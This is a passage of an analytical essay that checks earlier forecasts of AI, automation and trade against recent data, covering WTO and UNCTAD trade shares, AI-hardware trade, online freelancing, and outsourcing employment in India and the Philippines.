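Much of the rise in services' share of trade came from a weakness in goods trade that the WTO had not forecast. The WTO's forecast growth rates and shares together imply that services trade would grow by a little over 6 percent a year in real terms and goods trade by just under 5 percent. The services forecast looks good for 2023 to 2025, when services grew by about 6.9 percent a year, helped by tourists returning after the pandemic. Goods grew by only about 2 percent a year over the same period.

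Services' share of world exports may also be about to fall. UNCTAD's *International trade* (2026) estimates that services exports will grow by 7 percent in 2026, and UNCTAD expects the value of goods exports to grow by 18.8 percent. If both estimates hold, the share will drop from about 27 percent to about 25 percent, undoing half of the previous decade's rise. Most of the drop would be due to higher goods prices. Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the value of goods trade rose by 15 percent but its volume by only 3.5 percent, because energy became more expensive and demand for AI hardware was strong.

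The accuracy of the WTO's forecast for 2030 could depend partly on the price of oil that year. The same is true of its 2019 projection that services would make up a third of world trade by 2040. Services would reach that share if it kept rising by 4 points a decade, but one year of high goods prices can cancel five years of that growth.

### Total growth and the developing countries' share

The WTO's main forecast was that total trade would grow by 5.2 or 5.3 percent a year in real terms with the new technologies and by 3.3 percent without them. UNCTAD's figures allow a rough check. Services exports almost doubled in ten years to $9.7 trillion. If they rose from 23 to 27 percent of trade over that period, total trade grew from about $22 trillion to about $36 trillion, or a little over 5 percent a year.

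That figure is in current dollars, but the forecast excluded price changes, so the forecast came true only if the prices of traded goods and services did not rise at all in ten years. If they rose by 1.5 percent a year, for example, real growth was about 3.6 percent a year, much closer to the projection without new technology. The WTO's volume figures also suggest slower real growth, averaging a little over 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 when goods and services are weighted by their shares of trade.

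Digital technology may still have added to trade growth. The projection without new technology also left out the pandemic and the tariffs, so trade might have grown more slowly than 3.3 percent if companies had not had video calls and better logistics software. But trade did not grow as fast as the WTO's higher projection.

The forecast for developing countries was less accurate. The WTO expected their share of world exports to rise from 46 percent in 2015 to 51 percent in 2030, or to 57 percent if the countries that lagged in technology caught up. The first path implied a gain of 3 percentage points by 2024, and the second almost 7. UNCTAD's *Developing economies and trade* puts their share at 41 percent in 2024, up from 40 percent in 2012.

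Again, the levels are not comparable. UNCTAD's figure for developing economies' share of goods exports in 2025 was 46 percent, which happens to match the WTO model's starting figure. The match is misleading because UNCTAD's figure leaves out services, where developing economies had only 30 percent of exports in 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Developing economies’ trade in services*.

| Measure | WTO's model at the start | WTO's path to 2025 | Published figures |
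|---|---|---|---|
| Services' share of exports | 21% in 2016 | About 23.6% | 23% in 2015, 27% in 2025 |
| Real growth of trade | | 5.2–5.3% a year, or 3.3% without new technology | A little over 3% a year, 2023–25 |
| Developing countries' share of exports | 46% in 2015 | 49–53% | 40% in 2012, 41% in 2024 |

China's share of world exports rose from 9 percent in 2011 to 12 percent in 2024. The share of developing economies as a whole rose by less, so the others together seem to have lost about two points. Services exports were just as concentrated, with five Asian economies earning 57 percent of the developing-economy total in 2025. UNCTAD found that many of the rest had lost market share over the decade.

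So far the outcome is worse than in either of the WTO's scenarios. Companies can deliver only 16 percent of the least developed countries' services exports over a network, compared with 61 percent of developed economies', according to Down To Earth's *Services emerge as the hidden engine of global trade*. Cheaper digital trade does little for countries that mostly export transport and tourism.

### What the model left out

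The pandemic, the tariffs and the war with Iran all came after 2018, and nobody could reasonably have expected an economic model to include them. Such events also cause errors in much shorter forecasts. In October 2025, with less than three months left in the year, the WTO expected goods trade to grow by 2.4 percent in 2025. It first measured actual growth at 4.6 percent and later revised that to 4.2 percent. In March 2026 it expected growth of 1.9 percent for the year, and by October it had raised its forecast to 3.9 percent.

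Tariffs changed who traded with whom. US imports from China fell by 29 percent in 2025, and China's share of American imports fell to 9.3 percent, from more than 20 percent before the first tariffs of 2018. The share of world goods trade on most-favoured-nation terms, under which a country charges every WTO member the same tariff, fell from about 80 percent to 72 percent. Total goods trade still grew faster than expected, mainly because of AI.

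Trade in what the WTO calls AI-enabling goods, such as semiconductors, processors and data transmission equipment, grew by 21.9 percent in 2025 to $4.18 trillion. These goods made up about a sixth of goods trade that year and 42 percent of its growth, and 47 percent of growth in the first half of 2026. Trade in all other goods grew by 4.9 percent in 2025. If AI-enabling goods had grown at the same rate, goods trade would have risen by about 5 percent in value instead of 7.

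The WTO's list of AI-enabling goods is broad. Many of them go into ordinary electronics, and together they already made up about 13 percent of goods trade in 2022, before the boom. Some of their growth was a recovery from a weak period for electronics in 2022 and 2023. But the pattern is fairly clear in American imports. Imports of AI-enabling goods grew by 38.3 percent in 2025, while all other imports shrank by 1.2 percent.

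Data centres raise trade so much because countries import most of what goes into them. Studies cited by the WTO find that imports account for 70 to 90 percent of spending on computer equipment and AI investment, compared with less than 2 percent for construction. If a country's companies spend $1 billion less on buildings and $1 billion more on servers, total investment is unchanged but imports rise by at least $680 million.

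AI increased world trade, but the largest effect measurable so far comes from building AI, whereas the WTO had forecast gains from companies using it. Building AI increases trade in goods, so it lowers services' share of trade, which the WTO expected AI to raise. It also favours different countries. Poor countries hoping to sell office work gain nothing from it, while Asian economies account for 62 percent of trade in AI-enabling goods. Taiwan's goods exports grew by 35.1 percent in 2025.

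### Whether AI drove the growth in digital services

AI should affect digitally delivered services before other kinds of trade. These services include finance, software and professional work, and they make up a far larger category than outsourcing to poorer countries. The WTO put exports of them at $5.26 trillion in 2025, up 10 percent from the year before. European exporters sold 53.4 percent of the total and North American exporters 17.6 percent.

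The timing gives little support to the idea that large language models caused the growth. Andaman Partners' *Global services trade is shifting decisively toward digital delivery* (2026) puts the digitally delivered share of services exports at about 43 percent in 2015, over 60 percent in 2020 and 55 percent in 2025. The share peaked two years before ChatGPT, when the pandemic stopped tourists from travelling and sent office workers home. It fell afterwards mainly because travel recovered.

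Growth did not speed up after ChatGPT's release either. The volume of digitally delivered exports grew by 6.4 percent in 2023, 6.3 percent in 2024 and 5.7 percent in 2025. Computer services, which ought to benefit most from AI, more than doubled in value between 2019 and 2025, growing by an average of at least 12 percent a year, and grew by 11 percent in 2025. The WTO attributes part of that year's growth to firms adopting AI. This is plausible, but computer services were already growing this strongly before LLMs, so the growth can be explained without AI.

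Remote work is a much more likely cause of the pandemic boom in these services than AI, which in 2020 could do little of the work involved. UNCTAD, however, suggests that the use of AI probably helped drive the boom.

The WTO has tried to measure AI's part directly by combining a European survey of which firms use AI with data on what those firms export. It estimated that the European Union's exports of AI-enabled services rose from $230 billion in 2022 to $525 billion in 2024. In computing and telecommunications, the AI-enabled share doubled from 26 to 52 percent.

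These figures show how fast exporters took up AI, but they are weak evidence of how much trade AI created. Computing and telecommunications exports grew by $144 billion in those two years, from $489 billion to $633 billion. AI-enabled exports grew by $204 billion, while the rest shrank by $60 billion. At least $60 billion of the increase in AI-enabled exports therefore came from firms that were already exporting and started to use AI. The survey can't show how much of the other $144 billion came from AI rather than from growth the industry would have had anyway.

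Trade statistics are also weak evidence about jobs because they measure the value of exports. An Indian software company that serves the same clients with a tenth fewer programmers reports the same exports. Testing forecasts about telemigration therefore requires evidence about who does the work.

### Freelancers as a test of telemigration

Online freelancing is the closest thing to telemigration that researchers can observe in detail. A client in Sydney posts a job, people in Dhaka and Manila bid for it, and the platform records the task, the price, and the client's and freelancer's countries. Baldwin and Forslid had cited one such platform, Upwork, as an example of what was coming. Contracts are short, so clients can replace a freelancer with software for the next job without dismissing anyone.

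The most useful study of cross-border freelancing is *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026). It uses data from a large platform with workers in more than 100 countries, where 91 percent of transactions cross a border. The data run from January 2022 to December 2024 and cover more than 2,700 skills, from copy typing to sculpture.

Betai and Chen estimated each skill's exposure to generative AI by asking a GPT model how well AI could do the tasks the skill requires, compared with a person. They asked 100 times for each skill and averaged the answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, programming scored 9.3, British English translation 9.2 and proofreading 9.1, while genealogy scored 3.1 and asbestos removal 2.5. They then compared how much business the more exposed and less exposed skills lost after ChatGPT's release.

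At the average level of exposure, contracts going to workers in developing countries fell by 34 percent and the money paid for them by 43 percent, relative to the trend in unexposed skills. (The slides also give 53 percent for the fall in value, but 43 is more consistent with the regression.) Almost no skill is completely unexposed, so a comparison between two real skills may be clearer. The results imply that contracts for proofreading fell by about 30 percent relative to those for genealogy.

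Betai and Chen found no such effect in developed countries. The optimists had forecast nearly the opposite. Baldwin and Forslid expected technology to move office tasks from rich countries to poor ones, but in this case workers in poor countries lost the contracts.

Clients who stayed posted fewer jobs but with larger budgets, apparently because they used software for simple tasks and hired people for complicated ones. The number of active workers fell by 35 percent. Workers who stayed won 37 percent fewer jobs, but each was worth 41 percent more on average, so their earnings showed no clearly measurable change. The top 1 percent of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points. Freelancers tended to move into related skills, which were often just as exposed to AI as their old ones.

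The exposure scores come from a language model judging its own abilities, and some look wrong. It gave low scores to defunct products such as MySpace and Google Wave, which few clients were hiring for. It also gave 2.8 to COBOL, an old programming language, although software engineering scored 9.4. Such errors would more likely obscure an effect than create one. A more serious worry is that demand for online work boomed during the pandemic and was falling back by 2022. Comparing skills within the same week removes the part of that decline common to all skills, but demand for programming and design may have risen more than demand for genealogy, and so had further to fall.

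The study also measures relative losses, so the total fall in freelance work could be smaller than 34 percent. If a client stopped paying for proofreading and spent the money on an illustrator, the proofreader's loss and the illustrator's gain would both widen the gap between the two kinds of work.

Even so, this is much better evidence about telemigration than the world totals, which are too large to show the change. Digitally delivered exports grew by nearly $500 billion in 2025, so if freelance platforms lost several billion dollars of business from poorer countries, the total would barely be affected. Both findings can be true, because the industry that grew was mostly large companies in rich countries selling to each other.

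It is harder to know whether call centres and outsourcing firms will follow the freelancers. Large contracts run for years, and clients need someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, a World Bank case study by Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025), examines companies of this kind through interviews with 40 firms, 20 workers, and 15 officials and other stakeholders in the Philippines and Uzbekistan.

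Most of the people Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed thought of AI as a colleague or a coach, and few saw it as a competitor. Firms reported modest displacement, which mainly affected junior and lower-skilled workers. That resembles the American payroll data, in which firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI and kept their older staff. Bjurman Bergman and Wang also found that job advertisements for digital services in some economies had not recovered from their drop after ChatGPT's release.

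These interviews deserve somewhat less weight. Industry associations in both countries helped arrange the data collection, and companies that sell human labour to foreign clients have good reason not to tell a researcher that software is replacing it. Most firms were also using only a fraction of what AI tools could do, partly because they lacked engineers to adapt the tools to their work. Modest displacement at that stage is weak evidence of what will happen once they have adapted them.

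Bjurman Bergman and Wang expected the gains to go to large multinationals and to software companies, which, unlike most call centres, can build and sell AI systems. They describe an early shift towards selling "services as software", in which an AI agent delivers the finished result. A client who buys that no longer needs an offshore worker, though it may still buy from an offshore company.

### Baldwin's case after ChatGPT

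Richard Baldwin stood by his forecast in a December 2024 talk, summarised in *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization* (2024) by RIETI, a Japanese government-backed economics institute. He argued that generative AI would greatly speed up trade in office services because it makes foreign workers better substitutes for domestic ones. AI helps the least skilled workers most, by giving them some of the best workers' knowledge. It also hides differences in language and culture, and Baldwin expected simultaneous speech translation to remove more of them.

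To test this, he and Michael Wade hired 100 Americans and 100 South Africans online, and had half of each group use AI. Everyone wrote an email to a new client, invented an advertisement and analysed a table of sales. AI improved everybody's work and narrowed the gap between the two countries. The Americans cost twice as much, so a client would have more reason to hire South Africans.

Baldwin and Wade then paid American professionals to guess whether each answer came from an American or a foreigner. The professionals were right 60 percent of the time when the workers had not used AI. When the workers had used it, the professionals mostly could not tell. That is a small drop, since random guessing would be right about half the time.

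The more important limitation is that the experiment gave every task to a person. Baldwin and Wade compared an American using AI with a South African using AI, but a client can also give the email to the AI and hire neither. Baldwin answers that generative AI "does not automate work", because someone has to prompt it and check and correct what it writes. He told the audience that office work would not change much in the next five years, a claim that can be checked at the end of 2029.

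In *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), Richard Baldwin expected white-collar robots to take office jobs faster than new ones appeared. By 2024 he was less worried that software would replace people, even though it had become far better at office work. He argues that services, unlike factory products, differ from one customer to the next and so need human judgement. That may be right for consulting, but it is a weak argument for routine work such as resetting passwords.

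His model of offshoring can be used to weigh the two effects against each other. In the earlier invented example, labour was 70 percent of the cost and foreign labour was 60 percent cheaper than home labour, so buying abroad saved 42 percent. If AI helps foreign workers catch up and their cost falls from 40 to 30 percent of the home level, the saving rises to 49 percent and more work goes abroad, as Baldwin expects.

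If AI also does some of the work and labour falls to 40 percent of the cost, the saving drops to 28 percent. The work may still go abroad, because the saving exceeds a 20 percent cost of distance, but the foreign workers earn 12 for each 100 of original cost instead of 28. However much they catch up, the saving cannot exceed labour's share of the cost, so once that share falls below 42 percent, the saving must be smaller than it was at the start. Baldwin's forecast depends on AI raising the skills of foreign workers a lot while taking over only a little of what they do.

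Imazato Kazuyuki, an official at Japan's economy ministry, raised the same point when he commented on the talk, asking whether AI would remain an assistant or could come to automate whole services. Evidence from freelancing suggests that by 2024 it was already fully automating some simple tasks. The 41 percent rise in the value of the remaining contracts partly supports Baldwin, since clients were willing to pay foreigners for harder work, but there were fewer contracts and fewer people doing them.

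IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) describes a different argument, by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamas. In their theory, rich countries specialised in solving difficult problems before AI, and poorer ones in routine office work. AI's effect on that division of labour depends on how capable the AI is.

If AI agents are only as good as an ordinary office worker, companies in poorer countries can use them as extra staff. Their best people can then move from routine work to solving problems, and a country such as India might even begin to export that kind of work. If AI agents are as good as experts, poorer countries would instead specialise even more in routine work. Most data centres are in rich countries, above all the United States, so those countries gain a large new supply of problem solvers, who need more routine work done for them.

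In this theory, better AI surprisingly brings more routine work to Manila. This result depends on companies using their AI for hard problems and leaving routine work to people, which makes sense if computing power is scarce and expensive. If it becomes cheap, the same systems could do both, and the extra demand for routine work would go to software. Betai and Chen's results, with fewer simple contracts and more complicated ones, look more like the first case, though their data end in 2024, when the available agents were much weaker.

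Baldwin also observed that nobody in politics was seriously opposing trade in services, unlike trade with Chinese factories. That has started to change with American proposals to bring call centres back to the United States.

### Whether factories came home

The other forecast about automation and trade was that robots would return factory work to rich countries. Baldwin and Forslid expected this, but the WTO's economists did not.

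The most famous test was Adidas's Speedfactories, two highly automated shoe factories that it opened in Germany and the United States, close to its customers, and closed within a few years. One company's failure proves little, and some automated factories in rich countries have lasted. The WTO cited a Philips plant in the Netherlands where 128 robots made about 15 million shavers a year, work that the company might otherwise have sent to China. Trade statistics don't record a company's decision to keep a factory where it is.

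Some research supports the forecast. Betai and Chen cite a 2020 study by the economist Marius Faber as evidence that robots reduced the advantage of cheap foreign labour. Such an effect can be real in particular industries but too small to change the overall pattern of trade, which has not changed in the way the forecast implied. In its 2026 report, the WTO found no clear evidence of a widespread shift towards producing closer to home.

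American trade with China is the most useful case, because tariffs gave companies a strong extra reason to leave China. In 2025 American buyers bought less from China and more from India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. Some of these purchases may have been Chinese goods shipped through other countries, although research using data to 2024 found that indirect trade explained only a small part of the fall in imports from China. In either case the work stayed in Asia. Asia's goods exports grew by 9.5 percent by volume in 2025, and North America's grew by 3.1 percent.

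The ILO had expected reshoring to do the most social damage in Cambodia and Vietnam. Both countries tripled their share of world exports between 2014 and 2024, according to UNCTAD.

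## What happened in India and the Philippines

Factory work mostly stayed in Asia. Changes in office work are easier to track because the industry associations in India and the Philippines publish headcounts. HfS forecast those headcounts in 2016.

### India's forecast fall

HfS expected India's IT and outsourcing workforce to shrink from 3.39 million in 2015 to 2.91 million in 2021, according to domain-b. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau put it at 4.47 million in the 2021 financial year, which ended that March. The workforce had grown by 32 percent rather than shrinking by 14 percent, and the forecast was more than 1.5 million jobs too low. In a 2017 update, HfS forecast 3.2 million workers in 2022, but Nasscom (2022) counted more than 5 million, so the update underestimated the workforce by even more.

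Bank of America's forecast was the latest and the least accurate. In June 2021, Press Trust of India (2021) reported that the bank expected Indian software firms to cut 3 million jobs by 2022, about two-thirds of the industry's workforce at the time. Nasscom replied in *Job creation and Hiring in Indian IT-BPM industry* that the industry had just added 138,000 people and that its five largest companies planned to add more than 96,000 in the next year. The whole industry then added 445,000, the most in its history.

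HfS expected Indian jobs to fall by 14 percent, but they rose by 32 percent. If HfS was right about automation, the jobs identity implies that demand ended up about 54 percent higher than it assumed. HfS did underestimate demand somewhat. Phil Fersht of HfS told a reader of the 2017 forecast that he expected a modest rise in spending, whereas the industry's revenue grew by 7 or 8 percent a year from 2017 to 2020. But growth at that rate adds up to only about 50 percent over six years, so demand could explain the whole error only if HfS had expected no growth at all. Since it expected some, automation must also have been slower than it forecast.

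By 2017, HfS Research had evidence that barely half of the companies using robotic process automation were satisfied with it, and it thought they would need four or five years to turn the software into real savings on staff. It still forecast a fall in jobs, but moved most of the losses towards 2022.

### Hiring after the boom

The Indian industry's headcount rose in every year in the table below, which uses figures published by Nasscom or the government. Financial years run from April to March and are named by the year in which they end.

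| Financial year | Workers | Net new jobs | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.47 million | 138,000 | |
| 2022 | Just over 5 million | 445,000 | $227 billion |
| 2025 | 5.82 million | 133,000 | $297 billion |
| 2026 | 5.95 million | 135,000 | $315 billion |

The 2025 and 2026 figures are Nasscom's estimates, reported in *Nasscom outlook* (Shrikanth, 2026). The 2021 and 2022 rows don't quite add up, probably because Nasscom revises its older counts.

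Net hiring in the IT industry fell almost 70 percent, from a record 445,000 in 2022 to 135,000 in 2026. Business Standard's *The great IT reset* (2026) treats this as a sign that AI is disrupting the industry, but a comparison that starts from a record year will nearly always show a fall. The 2026 figure is almost the same as the 138,000 jobs added in 2021, before the hiring boom and before ChatGPT.

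Workforce growth has still slowed somewhat. Additions were about 3.2 percent of the workforce in 2021 and only 2.3 percent in 2026, although 2021 was the pandemic year and revenue grew by a healthy 6.1 percent in 2026. KPMG (2026) puts the workforce at 4.1 million in 2019, which implies growth of about 4.4 percent a year between 2019 and 2021. At that rate, India would have had about 5.5 million workers in 2026, fewer than it actually has. The workers above that trend were all added during the boom, and growth is now slower than before it.

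Revenue per worker has also risen, from roughly $44,000 in 2020 to $45,000 in 2022 and $53,000 in 2026. Inflation could account for most of the rise since 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, because American prices rose by more than a tenth over that period. Much of the industry's growth has also come from engineering and research work, which is probably worth more per person than routine support. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) puts revenue from engineering and research at $63 billion and revenue from business process work at $59 billion.

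### Two reports about the same companies

In October 2026 two news reports seemed to contradict each other about whether India's large IT companies were growing.

Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that India's five largest IT companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The five are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Most of the improvement came from the end of layoffs at TCS, which had decided to cut nearly 20,000 people in 2025. Without those cuts, the five companies might have added as many as 23,000 people between April and September 2025.

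A day earlier, Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, reported that IT and engineering headcount at major technology companies had fallen by 3 percent, according to data from the staffing firm Xpheno.

The five largest companies employ more than a million people, so a 3 percent fall there would mean losing over 30,000. The two reports conflict, so they probably covered different workers or periods. Xpheno looked at a wider group of companies and seems to have counted only technical staff, whereas the 16,055 includes everyone on the payroll. If Xpheno's comparison began in 2025, it would also include TCS's layoffs, which the half-year figure leaves out.

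Business Standard's article also includes a separate 3 percent figure. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told the newspaper that overall IT hiring had fallen by 3 percent. Companies recruited fewer people, but the workforce could still have grown.

Sharma's other remarks probably explain more of the difference than the choice of companies does. She said firms in software maintenance, manual testing and routine technical support were laying off more people with five to 12 years' experience than they were replacing. New graduates made up 60 to 65 percent of the five companies' net additions. A count that gives more weight to experienced engineers would therefore show a decline while the total number of people on the payroll rises.

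The pattern differs from the American payroll data, in which only the youngest workers lost ground. An Indian company with falling prices may prefer a cheap graduate with AI tools to an engineer with ten years of pay rises. But graduate hiring has also fallen, from about 380,000 a year at the industry's peak to about 180,000 now. Without those graduates, the workforce would have shrunk by about 45,000 last year instead of growing by 135,000.

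### How AI reaches the hubs through prices

Indian IT companies traditionally supplied engineers at a fraction of Western pay and billed clients for their time. A company that automated a task under such a contract would bill fewer hours and earn less, so companies had little reason to automate.

Clients have started to change these terms. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that clients want steep price cuts and that the big outsourcing companies increasingly tie their fees to results. A bank might pay for faster loan approvals, for example, regardless of how many programmers are involved. Executives also said they were losing some work because customers now use AI to do it themselves. Sudhir Singh, chief executive of the Indian IT company Coforge, told Business Standard that clients used to ask how many people he could supply and now ask "how many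 people do I still need".

When the price is fixed for a result, the outsourcing company keeps whatever it saves by automating. The price cut gives it a second reason to automate, because otherwise it would lose its profit. So the new contracts should speed up adoption.

Suppose a client pays $5 million a year for a team of 100 people to maintain its software, and AI allows 80 people to do the same work. The client knows this and demands a 15 percent discount. The contractor now receives $4.25 million a year for the work of 80 people. Each person does 25 percent more work but brings in only about 6 percent more revenue, because the client takes most of the gain.

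If the client then orders 28 percent more work at the lower price, the contractor needs 102 people, 2 percent more than before, and earns $5.44 million, 9 percent more. This invented contract somewhat resembles the Indian industry in 2026, when employment grew 2.3 percent and revenue 6.1 percent. It would be hard to tell from total jobs and revenue that automation had removed a fifth of the labour from every task in the example.

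Whether AI reduced employment in this example depends on why the client ordered more work. If the client would have ordered it anyway, the contractor would have needed 128 people without AI, so AI eliminated 26 jobs. If the client ordered more only because the price fell, AI created two jobs. Neither Nasscom's totals nor the contractor's accounts could show which explanation is right.

The extent of the repricing is unclear. Nasscom lists falling prices among the industry's constraints, and Shrikanth reports its estimate that about 85 percent of the 25 largest providers were running AI agents in 2025, but Nasscom puts revenue from AI work at only $10–12 billion, or 3 to 4 percent of the total. Gaurav Vasu of the consultancy UnearthInsight thinks the five largest companies are on course to increase their headcount by 3 to 4 percent this year while the industry's revenue grows by 2 to 4 percent.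 On those figures, growth at the largest companies still depends on hiring.

### Scoring the Philippine forecasts

HfS forecast that the Philippine workforce would grow by 8 percent, from about 1 million in 2015 to about 1.08 million in 2021. *The Big PH IT-BPM Leap*, a 2022 plan by the industry association IBPAP, gives 1.15 million for 2016 and 1.44 million for 2021. HfS got the direction right but underestimated the growth by a factor of about five.

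The forecast also seems to have been right about the cause. HfS had said that phone work would protect the Philippines, and the association's figures show that contact centres and business processing grew from 1 million workers in 2016 to 1.3 million in 2021, accounting for nearly all of the industry's growth. The forecast was therefore more accurate for the Philippines than for India, though it underestimated Philippine employment by several hundred thousand jobs.

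The ILO's 89 percent is much harder to judge because it estimated exposure, not job losses, and its horizon of a decade or two ends between 2026 and 2036. The industry has grown by 64 percent since the study's publication, to 1.89 million workers in 2025. Contact centres, the part closest to what the ILO studied, grew from 1.62 million workers in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to Quiambao's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026), and their association projects about 1.73 million for 2026.

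The ILO's 89 percent was badly wrong if read as the share of jobs that would disappear within ten years. For that to happen by 2036, contact centres would have to shrink by about 20 percent every year from now on, which has no obvious precedent in an industry of this kind. But as a claim about what machines can do, the figure looks more reasonable today than it did in 2016, when no software could handle an ordinary customer call.

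In 2024 the outsourcing industry brought in 8.2 percent of the Philippines' GDP and about 64 percent of its services exports, according to AMRO, which monitors the region's economies. Contact centres provided 89 percent of the industry's jobs, so the country has few other outsourcing jobs to fall back on.

### The lowered target for 2028

In 2022, IBPAP set a goal of 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In July 2026, it replaced that goal with a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million jobs and $43.3 to $50.5 billion in revenue (IBPAP, 2026). In the slower case, revenue still rises but employment falls below its 2025 level of 1.89 million (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026).

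The 2022 plan also had three scenarios, and the 2.5 million that newspapers usually quote was the most optimistic of them. The table compares the old and new scenarios and the revenue per worker that each implies.

| Scenario for 2028 | Published | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 2022 | $38.5 billion | 1.8 million | $21,400 |
| Baseline | 2022 | $48.4 billion | 2.1 million | $23,000 |
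| Aggressive | 2022 | $58.9 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| Slower | 2026 | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |
| Accelerated | 2026 | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| Actual 2025 figures | | About $40 billion | 1.89 million | $21,200 |

The economist J.C. Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times that the revision partly corrects an ambitious target. Reaching 2.5 million from the 2025 level would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year. The new best case requires about 4 percent, close to 2025's employment growth of 3.7 percent.

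In the table, the new range for jobs almost exactly covers the old constrained and baseline scenarios, so IBPAP has mainly dropped the aggressive one. That scenario was optimistic from the start, because it required the industry to grow about 8 percent a year, when it had grown less than 5 percent a year between 2016 and 2021. Malaya reported that IBPAP had agreed in advance to review the plan at its midpoint.

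IBPAP had done much the same thing in November 2019, when it cut its target for 2022 from 1.8 million jobs to between 1.42 and 1.57 million on the advice of the consultancy Everest Group (2019). BusinessWorld's *Outsourcing industry tempers goals* reported that a partner at Everest blamed slow growth partly on automation and described the theme as "doing more for less". The industry had 1.57 million workers in 2022, the top of the lowered range. Since IBPAP had set an unrealistic target and blamed automation three years before ChatGPT, it could easily have done so again.

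The case that AI has begun to separate revenue from jobs depends on two things that a simple correction doesn't explain.

In 2022, even the slower scenario had the Philippine IT-BPM industry adding about 300,000 jobs by 2028. The industry has since grown faster than the baseline required, but IBPAP now thinks employment could fall. *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026), a BusinessWorld report, attributes the change in outlook to AI, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries.

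IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing industry's trade group, expects the sector's revenue to grow by about 6 percent in 2026 and 7 percent in 2027, but jobs by only about 3 percent and 1.5 percent. Until now, the two have grown at similar rates. In 2023 revenue rose by 9.2 percent and employment by 8.2 percent, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi 2026), and in 2025 they rose by 5 and 4.4 percent.

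The separation of revenue growth from job growth is still mostly a forecast. Revenue per worker was about $19,900 in 2016, $20,700 in 2022 and $21,200 in 2025. The 2 percent rise in the three years after ChatGPT's release was less than inflation. In both of IBPAP's new scenarios, revenue per worker rises another 10 or 11 percent over the next three years. The goal predates worries about LLMs in Manila, since the 2022 document already aimed for a 13 percent rise by 2028.

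Revenue per worker could rise without automation if the industry shifted from contact centres to its other segments. Based on AMRO's figures, contact centres earned about $19,500 per worker in 2024 and the rest of the industry about $32,000. But raising the average by 10 percent this way would require the other segments to grow from 11 percent of the workforce to about 27 percent by 2028, which is very unlikely. IBPAP must be counting on more revenue from each contact-centre worker, either because clients pay more for harder calls or because software lets each agent handle more calls.

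Most of the cut to the headline target looks like a correction. The possibility of a fall in jobs is new, though, and AI is the most plausible reason IBPAP now includes it. Flat revenue per worker doesn't rule out automation. If clients are getting the savings through lower prices, as in India, each agent could be handling many more calls while revenue per agent hardly changes.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

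The end of the pandemic boom explains much of what happened in India. TCS hired more than 100,000 new graduates in 2022 and then 40,000 to 44,000 a year, and a company that recruits far ahead of demand will recruit less for a while afterwards. This explanation is less convincing after four years. TCS made only about 25,000 offers for the 2027 financial year, when it should long since have absorbed the extra graduates of 2022. The boom explains the Philippine figures poorly, since employment there was still growing by more than 8 percent in 2023.

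Another possible cause is that foreign companies have been opening their own offices in the hubs, which the industry calls global capability centres. When an American bank stops paying TCS and hires its own engineers in Bangalore, TCS loses the work but it stays in India. Nasscom lists these centres among the industry's sources of growth, and Manila Bulletin (2026) reports that the Philippines has about 160 of them and that IBPAP's president expects this year's growth to depend on them. The centres could explain weak hiring at the big contractors, but not slower growth in the national totals, which include the centres' staff and would have looked worse without them.

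This growth also suggests that companies still want staff abroad. A bank that sets up its own centre in Bangalore has to rent an office and recruit managers, so it must expect to need the staff for years. Baldwin's reasoning about foreign wages evidently still applies to the work these centres do.

American politics could also be a cause. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and the Federal Communications Commission's proposals may already be making clients wary of expanding in the Philippines, and Punongbayan thinks researchers should study this effect separately from automation.

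Comparing growth by client country is a fairly simple way to test whether American politics or AI caused the Philippine industry's slowdown. North American clients buy about 70 percent of the industry's services, and European and Asia-Pacific clients about 15 percent each. If American politics is the cause, work for Australian and British companies should keep growing at its old rate, whereas AI should slow growth everywhere. IBPAP's published totals don't divide recent growth by client country, but the association presumably could.

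So far, there is little evidence that the proposals have discouraged offshoring. Concentrix, a large customer-service company, recently announced a site in Quezon City for 4,000 workers, and more than a dozen foreign outsourcing companies have expanded in the Philippines over the past year. The proposals also can't explain India's weaker recruitment of programmers, because they concern call centres. They may matter more in combination with AI. A company that has to stop using agents in Manila could hire Americans at several times the cost, but it could also buy software, which would make the restriction much cheaper to comply with.

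IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, has given other reasons. In July 2026 he told reporters that buyers were taking longer to decide, and named South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Vietnam, Colombia and Costa Rica as rivals. Before the review he had blamed a shortage of skilled workers and rising costs. These are ordinary problems for a maturing industry and could slow hiring even without LLMs. A shortage of workers should raise pay, while falling demand should hold it down, so wage data would show which problem was more serious.

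The best evidence that AI plays some part is the kinds of job affected. Sharma says that Indian companies are cutting software maintenance, manual testing and basic support, while hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering roles is growing by about 16 percent a year. The end of a boom would not obviously affect manual testers more than other workers. But this evidence is one staffing executive's impressions rather than a controlled comparison, and companies under pressure tend to cut their cheapest, most standardised work first, whatever the cause of the pressure.

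### What the headcounts leave out

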